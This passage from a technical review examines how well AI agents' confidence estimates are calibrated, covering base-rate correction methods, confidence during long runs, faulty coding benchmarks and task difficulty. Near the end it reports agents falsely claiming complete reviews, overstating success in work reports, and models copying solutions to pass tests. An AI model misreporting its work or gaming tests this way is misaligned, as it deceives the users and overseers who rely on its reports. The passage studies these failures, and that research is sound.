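A step budget has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks with no step limit, and a quarter of those successes need more than 100 steps. A limit of 100 steps lowers the success rate to 60%. Half of all failures are then runs that would have succeeded with more steps, and until the cut-off they probably look like successful runs.

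The same thing happens when the grading rule gets stricter. If reviewers reject some runs that passed the automated tests, those runs now count as failures, although their signals are still confident. A step limit or a stricter grader can therefore make failures look more like successes even when the agent and its tasks haven't changed. If the owner corrects only for the lower base rate, the estimates will still be too high.

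### Estimating the new base rate

The correction needs the target's base rate, which the owner usually doesn't know. The bug-fixing agent from the first section makes a convenient example. These are its 400 source runs, after calibration:

| Estimate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 160 |

After the owner installs the repair script, the agent assigns a confidence of 0.6 to 125 of the next 300 reports and 0.2 to the other 175. The base rate has dropped from 40% to 20%, but nobody has checked the outcomes yet.

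The most direct way to estimate the new base rate is to check some of the runs. Suppose the owner picks 50 of the 300 runs at random and finds 10 successes. The estimated base rate is then 20%, give or take about 11 points (two standard errors). With that much uncertainty, a confidence of 0.6 could be corrected to anything from 0.18 to 0.50. The sample has to be random because the runs that finish first or are easiest to grade are likely to be unusual in other ways too.

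#### Counting high and low estimates

Another method needs no outcomes from the target. In the source, 75% of successful runs and 33.3% of failed runs had an estimate of 0.6. Under prior shift these shares stay the same, so if the new base rate is θ, the share of all runs with an estimate of 0.6 should be 0.75θ + 0.333(1 − θ). The actual share is 125 out of 300, or 41.7%. Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.417 − 0.333) ÷ (0.75 − 0.333) = 0.20.

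This makes r equal to 0.375. The estimates of 0.6 become 0.36 and those of 0.2 become 0.09, which are the true success rates of the two groups.

Saerens and colleagues described the confusion matrix method as standard. It is named after the table it uses, which counts how often each prediction goes with each outcome. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed it into black-box shift estimation and proved that the estimate converges to the true base rate as the data grow. The predictor can be biased or uncalibrated, because the method uses only counts. The method also requires that any outcome in the target occur in the source, and that the predictor respond differently to successes and failures.

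The method needs more data when the agent's estimates differ less between successes and failures. In the example, the denominator is 0.417, and 300 unchecked runs give a standard error of about 7 points. The owner could get the same precision by checking about 34 runs at random. If 60% of successes and 50% of failures had an estimate of 0.6, the denominator would be 0.1 and the same 300 runs would give a standard error of about 29 points, which is too large to be useful.

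The same equation has become popular for correcting success rates when a language model grades the work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If an agent's true success rate is 20%, this judge would pass 42% of its runs. The equation recovers the true rate: (0.42 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.20, or 20%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the equation to a 1978 epidemiological method by Rogan and Gladen.

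The correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same where they are applied as where they were measured. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines when corrected figures are systematically wrong or even rank two models in the wrong order. An upgrade to the agent could easily cause such errors. Suppose a new agent also succeeds on 20% of its runs, but its failures are more persuasive and the judge accepts 45% of them. The judge then passes 54% of the runs, and the old correction gives an estimated success rate of 40%.

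#### Expectation-maximization

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, based on the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which uses the estimates instead of counts. It starts with the original base rate as its guess. It then corrects every estimate using the current guess and takes the average of the corrected estimates as the next guess, repeating these two steps until the guess stops changing.

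For the 300 bug reports, the starting guess for the base rate is 0.40, so the first round leaves the estimates at 0.6 and 0.2. Their average across the reports is (125 × 0.6 + 175 × 0.2) ÷ 300, or 0.367, which becomes the next guess. With this guess, r is 0.868, the estimates become 0.566 and 0.178, and their average is 0.340. The next two guesses are 0.318 and 0.300. The guess is 0.241 after ten rounds and 0.211 after twenty, and it eventually settles at 0.20.

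EM is slow here because the estimates only weakly separate successes from failures. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in an experiment where their classifier was right about 90% of the time, but after five rounds in our example, the owner would still estimate the base rate at 29%. Saerens and colleagues also warned that the algorithm could get stuck at a local maximum. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) later proved that it finds the best solution.

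EM was usually more accurate than the confusion matrix in the 2002 experiments. On artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers from two classes, then tested it on samples in which one class made up only 10%. EM estimated that share at 14.7%, and the confusion matrix estimated it at 18.1%. Even EM's smaller error noticeably affects calibration. An estimate of 0.90 should be corrected to 0.50 in those samples, but using a base rate of 14.7% gives 0.61.

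Adjusting estimates that don't need it can also do harm, so testing first whether the base rate has changed is useful. Saerens and colleagues derived a test that detected every change in this experiment and raised no false alarms. Lipton and colleagues showed that under prior shift, comparing the predictions is enough to detect a change, since their distribution changes only if the base rate does.

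*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied a test of this kind to language models that choose from a list of options. The test compares the model's last 50 choices with how often the model used to choose each option. It detected 95–99% of changes in how often each option was correct, which monitors of the model's confidence or of the input text had missed. However, these were large changes, in which some news topics became 10 or 100 times rarer than others. In the bug-fixing example, halving the agent's success rate lowers the share of runs with an estimate of 0.6 only from 50% to 41.7%. That drop is little more than one standard error in a window of 50 runs, so the test would often miss it.

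### What unchecked runs cannot show

Suppose that the owner had never installed the repair script and the new reports included fewer easy bugs. The agent again gives 0.6 to 125 runs and 0.2 to 175, and these estimates are still right for the runs that receive them. This is covariate shift. The base rate is now 36.7%, and the estimates need no correction. Yet the confusion matrix and EM would again give a base rate of 20%, because their only inputs are the same counts, 125 and 175, and they would lower the 0.6 estimates to 0.36.

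Lipton and colleagues point out that the problem can't be solved without an assumption about what stays the same. They recommend assuming prior shift when the outcome causes the signals, as a disease causes symptoms. The right assumption for agents is less clear, because a task's difficulty affects both the signals and the outcome, and an agent's confidence may already partly reflect that difficulty. If an agent's average estimate and success rate both fall from 0.8 on short tasks to 0.5 on long ones, the agent may well be calibrated on both kinds of task. Correcting for prior shift would then multiply the odds by 0.25, which would count the difficulty twice and turn an estimate of 0.5 into 0.2.

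The error is worse when failures look more like successes. Suppose the base rate falls to 20% and, because the new codebase has few tests, the share of failed runs that get an estimate of 0.6 rises from one third to two thirds. That estimate then applies to 45 successes and 160 failures, or 68.3% of the 300 runs. Both methods would wrongly indicate that the base rate had risen to 84%. The correction would therefore raise the estimates of 0.6 to 0.92, although only 22% of those runs succeed. Using the true base rate would give a corrected estimate of 0.36, which is closer but still too high.

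The owner could not detect the problem from the 300 estimates alone, because any share between 33.3% and 75% is consistent with some base rate. Only a share outside that range would prove that the signals had changed. Estimates on a finer scale allow a stricter check, since under prior shift their distribution must be a mixture of the two source distributions. Some harmful changes would pass that check too, so I would not rely on either method in a new environment without checking some outcomes. A random sample of 50 outcomes would contain about 10 successes if the base rate were 20% and about 42 if it were 84%.

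### Why calibration on the source comes first

EM treats each estimate as the true probability of success in the source. If the estimates are too high there, EM can fail even when nothing has changed. Before calibration, the bug-fixing agent's estimates were 0.9 and 0.5, and the base rate was 0.4. Both estimates are above 0.4, so EM treats every run as evidence that success has become more common. When EM is applied to the same runs that the owner used as the source, the base rate it calculates rises in every round and ends at 100%.

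As a simple safeguard, Alexandari and colleagues recommend using the average estimate in the source, here 0.7, as the source base rate instead of the actual share of successes. They prove that EM then leaves the base rate unchanged when nothing has changed. But the estimates can still be wrong. On the 300 new reports, EM would settle on a base rate of 52.5% and adjust the estimates to 0.81 and 0.32, when the true success rates are 36% and 9%. The confusion matrix would give the correct base rate of 20%, but using it to adjust an uncalibrated estimate of 0.9 would still give 0.77.

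Their full procedure therefore calibrates the estimates on labelled source data, averages them to get the source base rate, runs EM on the target data, and then corrects the target estimates. In their tests on images, this worked better than the confusion-matrix methods, but temperature scaling was often not good enough for the calibration step. For example, it would leave the agent's raw estimate of 0.5 unchanged and could not bring its 0.9 below 0.5, so the average could never reach the true base rate of 0.4. The calibrator also needs a term that shifts all the log-odds up or down, as Platt scaling has.

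Recent results on language models agree with this. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. They resampled five datasets to change how often each answer was correct without changing the texts belonging to it, which guarantees prior shift. On a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, EM alone lowered Jev's ECE from 0.271 to 0.254. First calibrating with the extra shift term on labelled source data, then applying EM, lowered it to 0.071. Most of the improvement came from fixing calibration errors that existed before the shift.

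Iqbal and colleagues normally set the source base rate to the model's average prediction, as Alexandari and colleagues recommend. When they used the true frequencies instead, EM left every model without task-specific training worse calibrated than it was before correction, both on this dataset and on one of financial news.

At moderate strength, the shifts themselves mostly raised the ECE by less than 1.5 points. This small increase doesn't show that prior shift is a minor problem for agents, because Iqbal and colleagues changed how often each answer was the correct one, not how often the model was right. If complaints become more common and a model recognizes them as well as it recognizes other messages, its success rate stays the same. For an agent's success estimate, the two classes are success and failure, so any change in their frequencies changes the success rate. The shifts in this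 experiment were also random and could make the task easier or harder, whereas task length tends to push the success rate in one direction.

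## Confidence recorded while agents work through long tasks

An agent can give a new confidence estimate after every step, not only at the start of the job. If the estimate fell whenever the work went wrong, the owner in the opening example could step in early. Three studies recorded such estimates during runs with many steps and compared them with the outcomes.

If an agent's confidence estimates are calibrated at every step, their average over a fixed set of runs stays equal to the success rate. Estimates rise in some runs and fall in others as the agent learns more, but the changes cancel out. If the average drifts up or down over the same runs, the estimates must have been miscalibrated at some point.

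### Estimates after every tool call

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task asks an agent to fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. Five models were from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 twice because it ran both with and without reasoning. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls, a limit that rarely constrained them.

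After every call, the agent had to estimate the probability that it would resolve the issue with its remaining calls. It gave one more estimate after submitting its work. Barkan and colleagues told the models that the experiment tested the accuracy of these estimates, not their success on the task.

All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially. When an agent finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward. The averages therefore cover the same tasks throughout, and the rise in the Sonnet models' overconfidence can't come from easy tasks dropping out. But the average at call 60 includes both agents that are still working and agents that finished long before.

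The Sonnet models' discrimination improved over the first steps and later fell below its starting level. Barkan and colleagues explain that these models quickly gained confidence in runs that went on to succeed, and slowly gained it in runs that went on to fail. Some invented figures for an agent that succeeds in half its runs show the effect:

| Point in the run | Mean estimate, successful runs | Mean estimate, failed runs | Overconfidence gap | Difference between successes and failures |
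|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Early | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The calibration gap grows throughout, while the difference in confidence between successful and failed runs widens and then almost disappears. The early estimates are therefore more useful than the late ones for deciding which of this agent's runs to check.

Several Sonnet models discriminated much better in their estimates after submitting their work than in those from their last steps. But only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submission than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Reasoning models did about the same as the others or worse, in both overconfidence and discrimination, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better.

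An agent in the middle of a long task usually doesn't know whether its work will pass. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models feedback on whether their work passed. They offered each model nine short programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Some models, notably the Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts and made more money, but every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%. The models accepted contracts fairly consistently when their estimate was above some threshold, which suggests that their stated confidence is related to how they act.

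### Estimates from a second agent

An owner could also ask another agent to watch the run. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks whose average change covers 107 lines in about four files. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agent doing the work. It estimated the chance of success before the run, using the task and the existing code; after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, using the record of the run so far; and after the run, using the finished patch. In an adversarial version of the final review, the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

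The table gives the overconfidence gap in percentage points.

| Model | Success rate | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch | Finished patch, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 | 32 | 28 | 12 | 39 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 65 | 58 | 45 | 55 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 31 | 10 | −10 | 34 | 20 |

The ordinary reviewers of finished patches gave average estimates of 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's estimates before the run averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

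The average estimate fell during the run for all three models. Claude's fell the most, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The average then jumped when the reviewer saw a finished patch. Calibrated estimates would not have changed on average, so neither the fall nor the jump was justified. The estimates also did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, since the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's even fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

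Claude's small gap at the half-way point is therefore misleading. The average estimate was falling from much too high to too low, and happened to be close to the success rate at that point. The AUROC there was 0.52, close to chance, so an owner couldn't have used the estimates to decide which runs to stop.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, a reviewer put the chance of success at 45% because the setting's correct internal name was hard to know. After seeing a neat implementation, a reviewer put it at 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, reviewers distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the run than when they saw the finished patch. But each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the uncertainty is large. For GPT's finished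 patches, the AUROC was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70.

#### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

The adversarial prompt reduced the overconfidence gap by 13 to 15 points in every model. In one case, an agent had added a single line that was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer found that another function would still leave the identifier out and lowered the estimate to 25%, and the patch did fail. Adversarial review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

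When reviewers are this overconfident, any prompt that makes them more pessimistic will improve calibration. That seems to explain the whole improvement for GPT-5.2-Codex. The adversarial prompt lowered its estimates by 0.11 for patches that worked and 0.12 for patches that didn't, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. For the other two models, estimates fell more for failed patches than for working ones (0.18 compared with 0.05 for Gemini, 0.16 compared with 0.08 for Claude). That would mean the prompt helped them distinguish the two, but the differences were not statistically significant.

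Even with the adversarial prompt, the Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. These are worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 they would have scored by using their own overall success rates as the prediction for every task. Asking several models isn't a safeguard either. Before the runs, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

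### Search agents that change direction

An agent searching the web for an obscure fact may have no sign of success until it finds the answer, whereas a coding agent can run its program to see whether it works. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied search agents in *Last Step Matters*, using five open-weight models with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, from its Chinese counterpart, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run.

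The models' average confidence was 77% halfway through the runs and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 halfway through and 0.34 at the end. Both ECEs equal the difference between average confidence and the success rate, which happens only when estimates are too high at practically every confidence level.

The main prompt behind the half-way figures asked for the probability that the current step would find relevant information, not that the whole run would succeed. An agent could be right to expect the current step to help and still never find the answer, so the 46-point difference isn't a clean measurement of overconfidence about the run. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, but compared only their discrimination, using one model and two of the benchmarks.

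Discrimination improved most at the final step. Halfway through a run, verbalized confidence had a mean AUROC of about 0.60, and neither token probabilities nor a combination of the signals did better. All of them were still below 0.70 when 90% of the run was over, but the AUROC of verbalized confidence rose to 0.85 at the final step. The two prompts about the final answer showed the same late rise, so the wording of the main prompt can't explain it.

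Final confidence was a good guide to which answers to distrust, even though it overstated the chance of success. Li and colleagues found that 95% of runs with a final confidence below 80% had failed, and these made up 46% of all failures. Of the runs with a final confidence below 90%, 88% had failed, making up 76% of all failures. If these averages are treated as results from a single pool of runs, they imply that about four in five runs with a final confidence between 80% and 90% failed.

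In a comparison by Li and colleagues, restarting the task whenever the agent's final confidence was below 90% gave more correct answers than asking it to reconsider during the run whenever its confidence dropped below 80%. This held for both models and all three benchmarks in the comparison, with the two methods using a similar number of steps.

#### Path switching

Confidence half-way through a task only weakly distinguishes successes from failures. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, and then for headmasters whose student had won a Nobel Prize, with 60% confidence. When it combined the clues, its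 confidence was only 55%, but that search led to Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. The fall from 70% to 60% was a poor guide to the outcome because it came from searches that the agent soon gave up. High confidence in a promising but false lead would make an owner too optimistic.

Li and colleagues counted such changes by searching the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. In 200 hand-labelled runs, the method missed about a quarter of the changes but raised almost no false alarms.

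In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Difficult questions could produce this pattern if they cause both more switches and less reliable confidence, so Li and colleagues divided one model's BrowseComp questions into three groups by how often the model solved them. The AUROC still rose in each group:

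| Questions | Success rate | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 91% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

This rules out difficulty as the whole explanation, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence. That alone might make an agent better at judging its chances, even if it never changed direction. An owner also can't use the pattern directly, because nobody knows during the run whether a switch will be the last.

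#### Better discrimination on command-line tasks

Li and colleagues expected path switching to matter less when an agent's actions have lasting effects. An agent can abandon a web search without consequences, but files it has created or changed remain and limit what it can do next. The researchers tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Only half of the runs contained a switch, with an average of about two per run.

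| Model | AUROC at 20% | AUROC at 50% | AUROC at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The half-way values are clearly better than those on the search tasks, where the same three models averaged 0.58 to 0.59. This result fits the path-switching explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two kinds of task differ in other ways. For example, command-line tools return error messages, which can alert an agent to a problem long before the task ends.

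Much of the discrimination was already there after a fifth of the run, which suggests another explanation, that agents may recognize which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* warns that a predictor can score well this way without detecting whether the current run is going wrong. An estimate based on difficulty can help an owner decide whether to start a task, but someone deciding whether to interrupt a run needs to know how that run is going.

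### Why the three studies seem to disagree

Taken together, the results include almost every combination of better and worse calibration with better and worse discrimination.

| Models and period | Overconfidence gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet models, first call to last (Barkan and colleagues) | Grew | Rose, then fell below its starting level |
| GPT-4o, first call to last (Barkan and colleagues) | Shrank | Improved |
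| GPT-5.2-Codex, 25% to 75% (Kaddour and colleagues) | 32 to 12 points | AUROC stayed at 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 25% to 75% (Kaddour and colleagues) | 65 to 45 points | AUROC 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 25% to 75% (Kaddour and colleagues) | 31 to −10 points | AUROC 0.62 to 0.52 |
| Five open-weight models, 50% to the end (Li and colleagues) | 46 to 34 points | AUROC 0.60 to 0.85 |

These results are consistent because a model's average confidence can move closer to its success rate without its ranking improving, and the reverse is also possible. Over the first half of the run, Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence moved closer to its success rate while its ranking got worse. The open-weight models' ranking became good at the end, although their confidence was still more than twice their success rate.

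The direction in which confidence moves is harder to reconcile. It rose in the Sonnet models and fell in the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The most obvious difference is who gave the estimate. The Sonnet agents judged their own ongoing work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh agent read a partial record, with instructions to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. A fresh agent that sees an unfinished fix may doubt that it will ever be finished, and that doubt disappears once there is a complete patch. The models and tasks also differed, so the studies cannot show which difference matters most. All three studies relied on prompting, whereas Hathidara trained models against final outcomes.

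One possible cause of weak discrimination halfway through a run is that the outcome is still open. If every run has a 50% chance of success at that point, even perfect estimates will have an AUROC of 0.5. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining chance of success by restarting agents from intermediate points of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified and recording how often the new attempts succeeded. AI judges had marked the step where each run first appeared to go wrong, but in 66% of cases the chance of success did not drop there. An agent may therefore be right to stay confident after an apparent mistake.

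The other possible cause is that the agent's stated confidence leaves out available information. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7 as it searched and look for warning signs such as repeated failures. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found that a model's internal activations predict failure before its visible behaviour becomes comparably informative. So a low AUROC for stated confidence doesn't mean the failures were unpredictable.

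None of these trends within runs shows how calibration changes as tasks get longer. Every step of a run has the same eventual outcome, so the success rate in a fixed set of runs is the same at every step. But the success rate is lower on long tasks than on short ones, so an agent that is well calibrated on short tasks will be overconfident on long ones if its confidence stays the same. An agent could also become more overconfident during every run and still have the same average gap between confidence and success rate on short and long tasks.

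The number of steps also doesn't determine how well confidence ranks finished runs. Across Li and colleagues' five models, final confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.89 on BrowseComp, where runs averaged 32 steps, and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where they averaged 14. The two benchmarks differ in much more than run length, so a proper test has to compare tasks whose length and difficulty are known.

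### How much faulty tests could explain

Another objection is that the tests in both programming benchmarks reject some correct work, which makes a model's high confidence in that work look like overconfidence.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, out of the benchmark's 500. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks they reviewed. In one task, the model has to make a diagram-drawing program use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails.

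About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If the other tasks are sound, the faults could have lowered a model's measured success rate by at most 16 points, and only if the model solved every faulty task correctly but was marked wrong. Exposure to the tasks in training has the opposite effect, making them easier to pass and overconfidence look smaller. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions.

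Faulty tests also can't explain why the Sonnet models became more overconfident during their runs. The tests score each run once, at the end, and that result applies to every estimate in the run. Correcting a wrong result would therefore lower the overconfidence gap by the same amount at the first call and the last.

The objection is more serious for Kaddour and colleagues' results. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human checks classed 27.4% as broken, and a group of engineers classed 34.1%.

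Suppose 30 of Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks were broken and rejected every correct solution. GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 successes would then all come from the 70 sound tasks, a success rate of 50% on those tasks. If it also solved half of the broken tasks, its true success rate across all 100 would be 50% instead of 35%, and the gap would shrink by 15 points. The table applies the same reasoning to all three models and adds an extreme case in which they solved every broken task.

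| Model | Measured gap | Gap if broken tasks are as hard as the others | Gap if the model solved every broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 | 24 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 46 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 | 22 | 4 |

On the middle assumption, faulty tests account for a bit more than a third of the gap for GPT and Claude, and about a sixth for Gemini. Even these shares are probably too high. Some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as broken have tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. The automated review found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4%. Models can also pass some of the other broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit, which couldn't happen if 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass. Some passes are also undeserved. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly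 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, found models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

Wrongly recorded outcomes also make discrimination look worse, because confident estimates for correct work count as mistakes. In the GPT example, 15 of the 65 recorded failures would really be successes. If their estimates resemble those of the other successes, the true AUROC would be about 0.60, compared with the measured 0.58. Faulty tests therefore explain very little of the reviewers' difficulty telling good patches from bad ones.

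Li and colleagues' results on search tasks don't depend on these tests, because they used another model to compare each final answer with the known correct one. That model can make mistakes too, but it would have to reject about as many correct answers as it accepted to explain the 34-point gap at the end.

### What more recent agents claim about their work

The newest proprietary models in the three studies are GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are all older than Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. The closest evidence from later in 2026 is about what agents claim in their final reports rather than the probabilities they give.

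*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) tested eight proprietary frontier models and four open-weight ones on reviewing a set of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model), the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files, so about 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report. The researchers compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened, so faulty tests cannot explain the result. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

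*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a 2026 study, found that 235 of the inaccurate claims in agents' work reports, or 69%, overstated how far the agent had succeeded. One agent raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, reported that the task was done, and told the user to search again to see everything. The user interface still requested only 100 results, so the change had no effect there. Because such reports don't include probabilities, they can't show whether later models' estimates of 80% are better calibrated than those of earlier models.

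## Overconfidence compared across tasks of different length and difficulty

To find out whether overconfidence grows with task length, researchers have to compare calibration across tasks, not within runs. Long tasks tend to differ from short ones in several ways at once, so it helps to separate four quantities:

- human time, which is how long a skilled person needs for the task
- the number of steps the agent takes
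- difficulty, which for a given agent means how often its attempts at the task fail
- position, which is how far into a run the agent gives its estimate

Tasks that take people longer don't always take agents more steps, and neither measure determines how difficult a task is. For example, an expert may need ten minutes to find the flaw in a short proof, while an agent may answer in a single step and still usually get it wrong.

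The search tasks that Li and colleagues used show how loosely steps and difficulty can be related:

| Question set | Average steps per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5 | 34% |
| BrowseComp, Chinese version | 20.7 | 50% |
| BrowseComp | 31.6 | 32% |

In Li and colleagues' tests, runs on BrowseComp were more than twice as long as runs on Humanity's Last Exam, but the success rates were nearly equal. The third set, whose runs were of intermediate length, was the easiest. Li and colleagues give calibration figures only for all three sets together, so we can't tell from their results whether overconfidence varies with the number of steps or with the success rate.

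### How difficulty alone can produce the pattern

Zhang and colleagues measured agents' verbalized confidence on question sets of very different difficulty. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12 on SimpleQA, which asks for simple facts, 0.45 on GPQA and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, changed much less, with values of 0.66, 0.59 and 0.61 on the same sets. The harder sets mainly increased overconfidence and had little effect on this ranking.

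An agent that always estimated 0.85 would have the same three ECEs if it answered 73%, 40% and 19% of the questions correctly. These success rates are invented, but they show that constant confidence is enough to produce the pattern. The three sets also differ in subject and probably in the number of steps they require, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate difficulty either.

Low success rates leave more room for overconfidence, because no confidence estimate can exceed 1. If the gap between confidence and success rate is larger on long tasks than on short ones, the lower success rate on long tasks might fully explain the difference.

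Models can also be overconfident when there is only one step. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict, before writing any code, whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, working as an agent, was overconfident on all five benchmarks, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66. That range is nearly as wide as in Zhang and colleagues' results, and it also comes from comparing benchmarks that may differ in many ways.

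How models compare with people, whose overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty, is less clear. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found the models less sensitive to difficulty. Barkan and colleagues describe this as a difference in calibration. The finding could be good or bad news for long tasks, because "less sensitive to difficulty" can mean two things. If a model's overconfidence changes little between easy and hard questions, its confidence must fall along with its success rate. If its confidence changes little, its overconfidence grows as its success rate falls, as it does for the agent that always answers 0.85. Multiple-choice questions also limit how far success can fall, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

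### Difficulty levels within one benchmark

Comparing tasks within a single benchmark removes some of these differences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web and handling files. GAIA has three levels: simple lookups, reasoning over several steps, and complex coordination of several tools. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing, so the ratings came at the same point in the task at every level.

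The study's calibration score is 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE), and the study also reports AUROC and a Brier score. On average, both calibration and discrimination got modestly worse on harder tasks, but the models varied considerably. Claude models' confidence estimates, in particular, stayed close to their success rates as tasks became more complex. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the newest models in the study, was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

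Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. An agent that reports about the same confidence on every task can have the same ECE on easy tasks, where its estimates are too low, as on hard ones, where they are too high. To test whether overconfidence grows with task length or difficulty, researchers need to report average confidence minus accuracy at each level, as well as the ECE.

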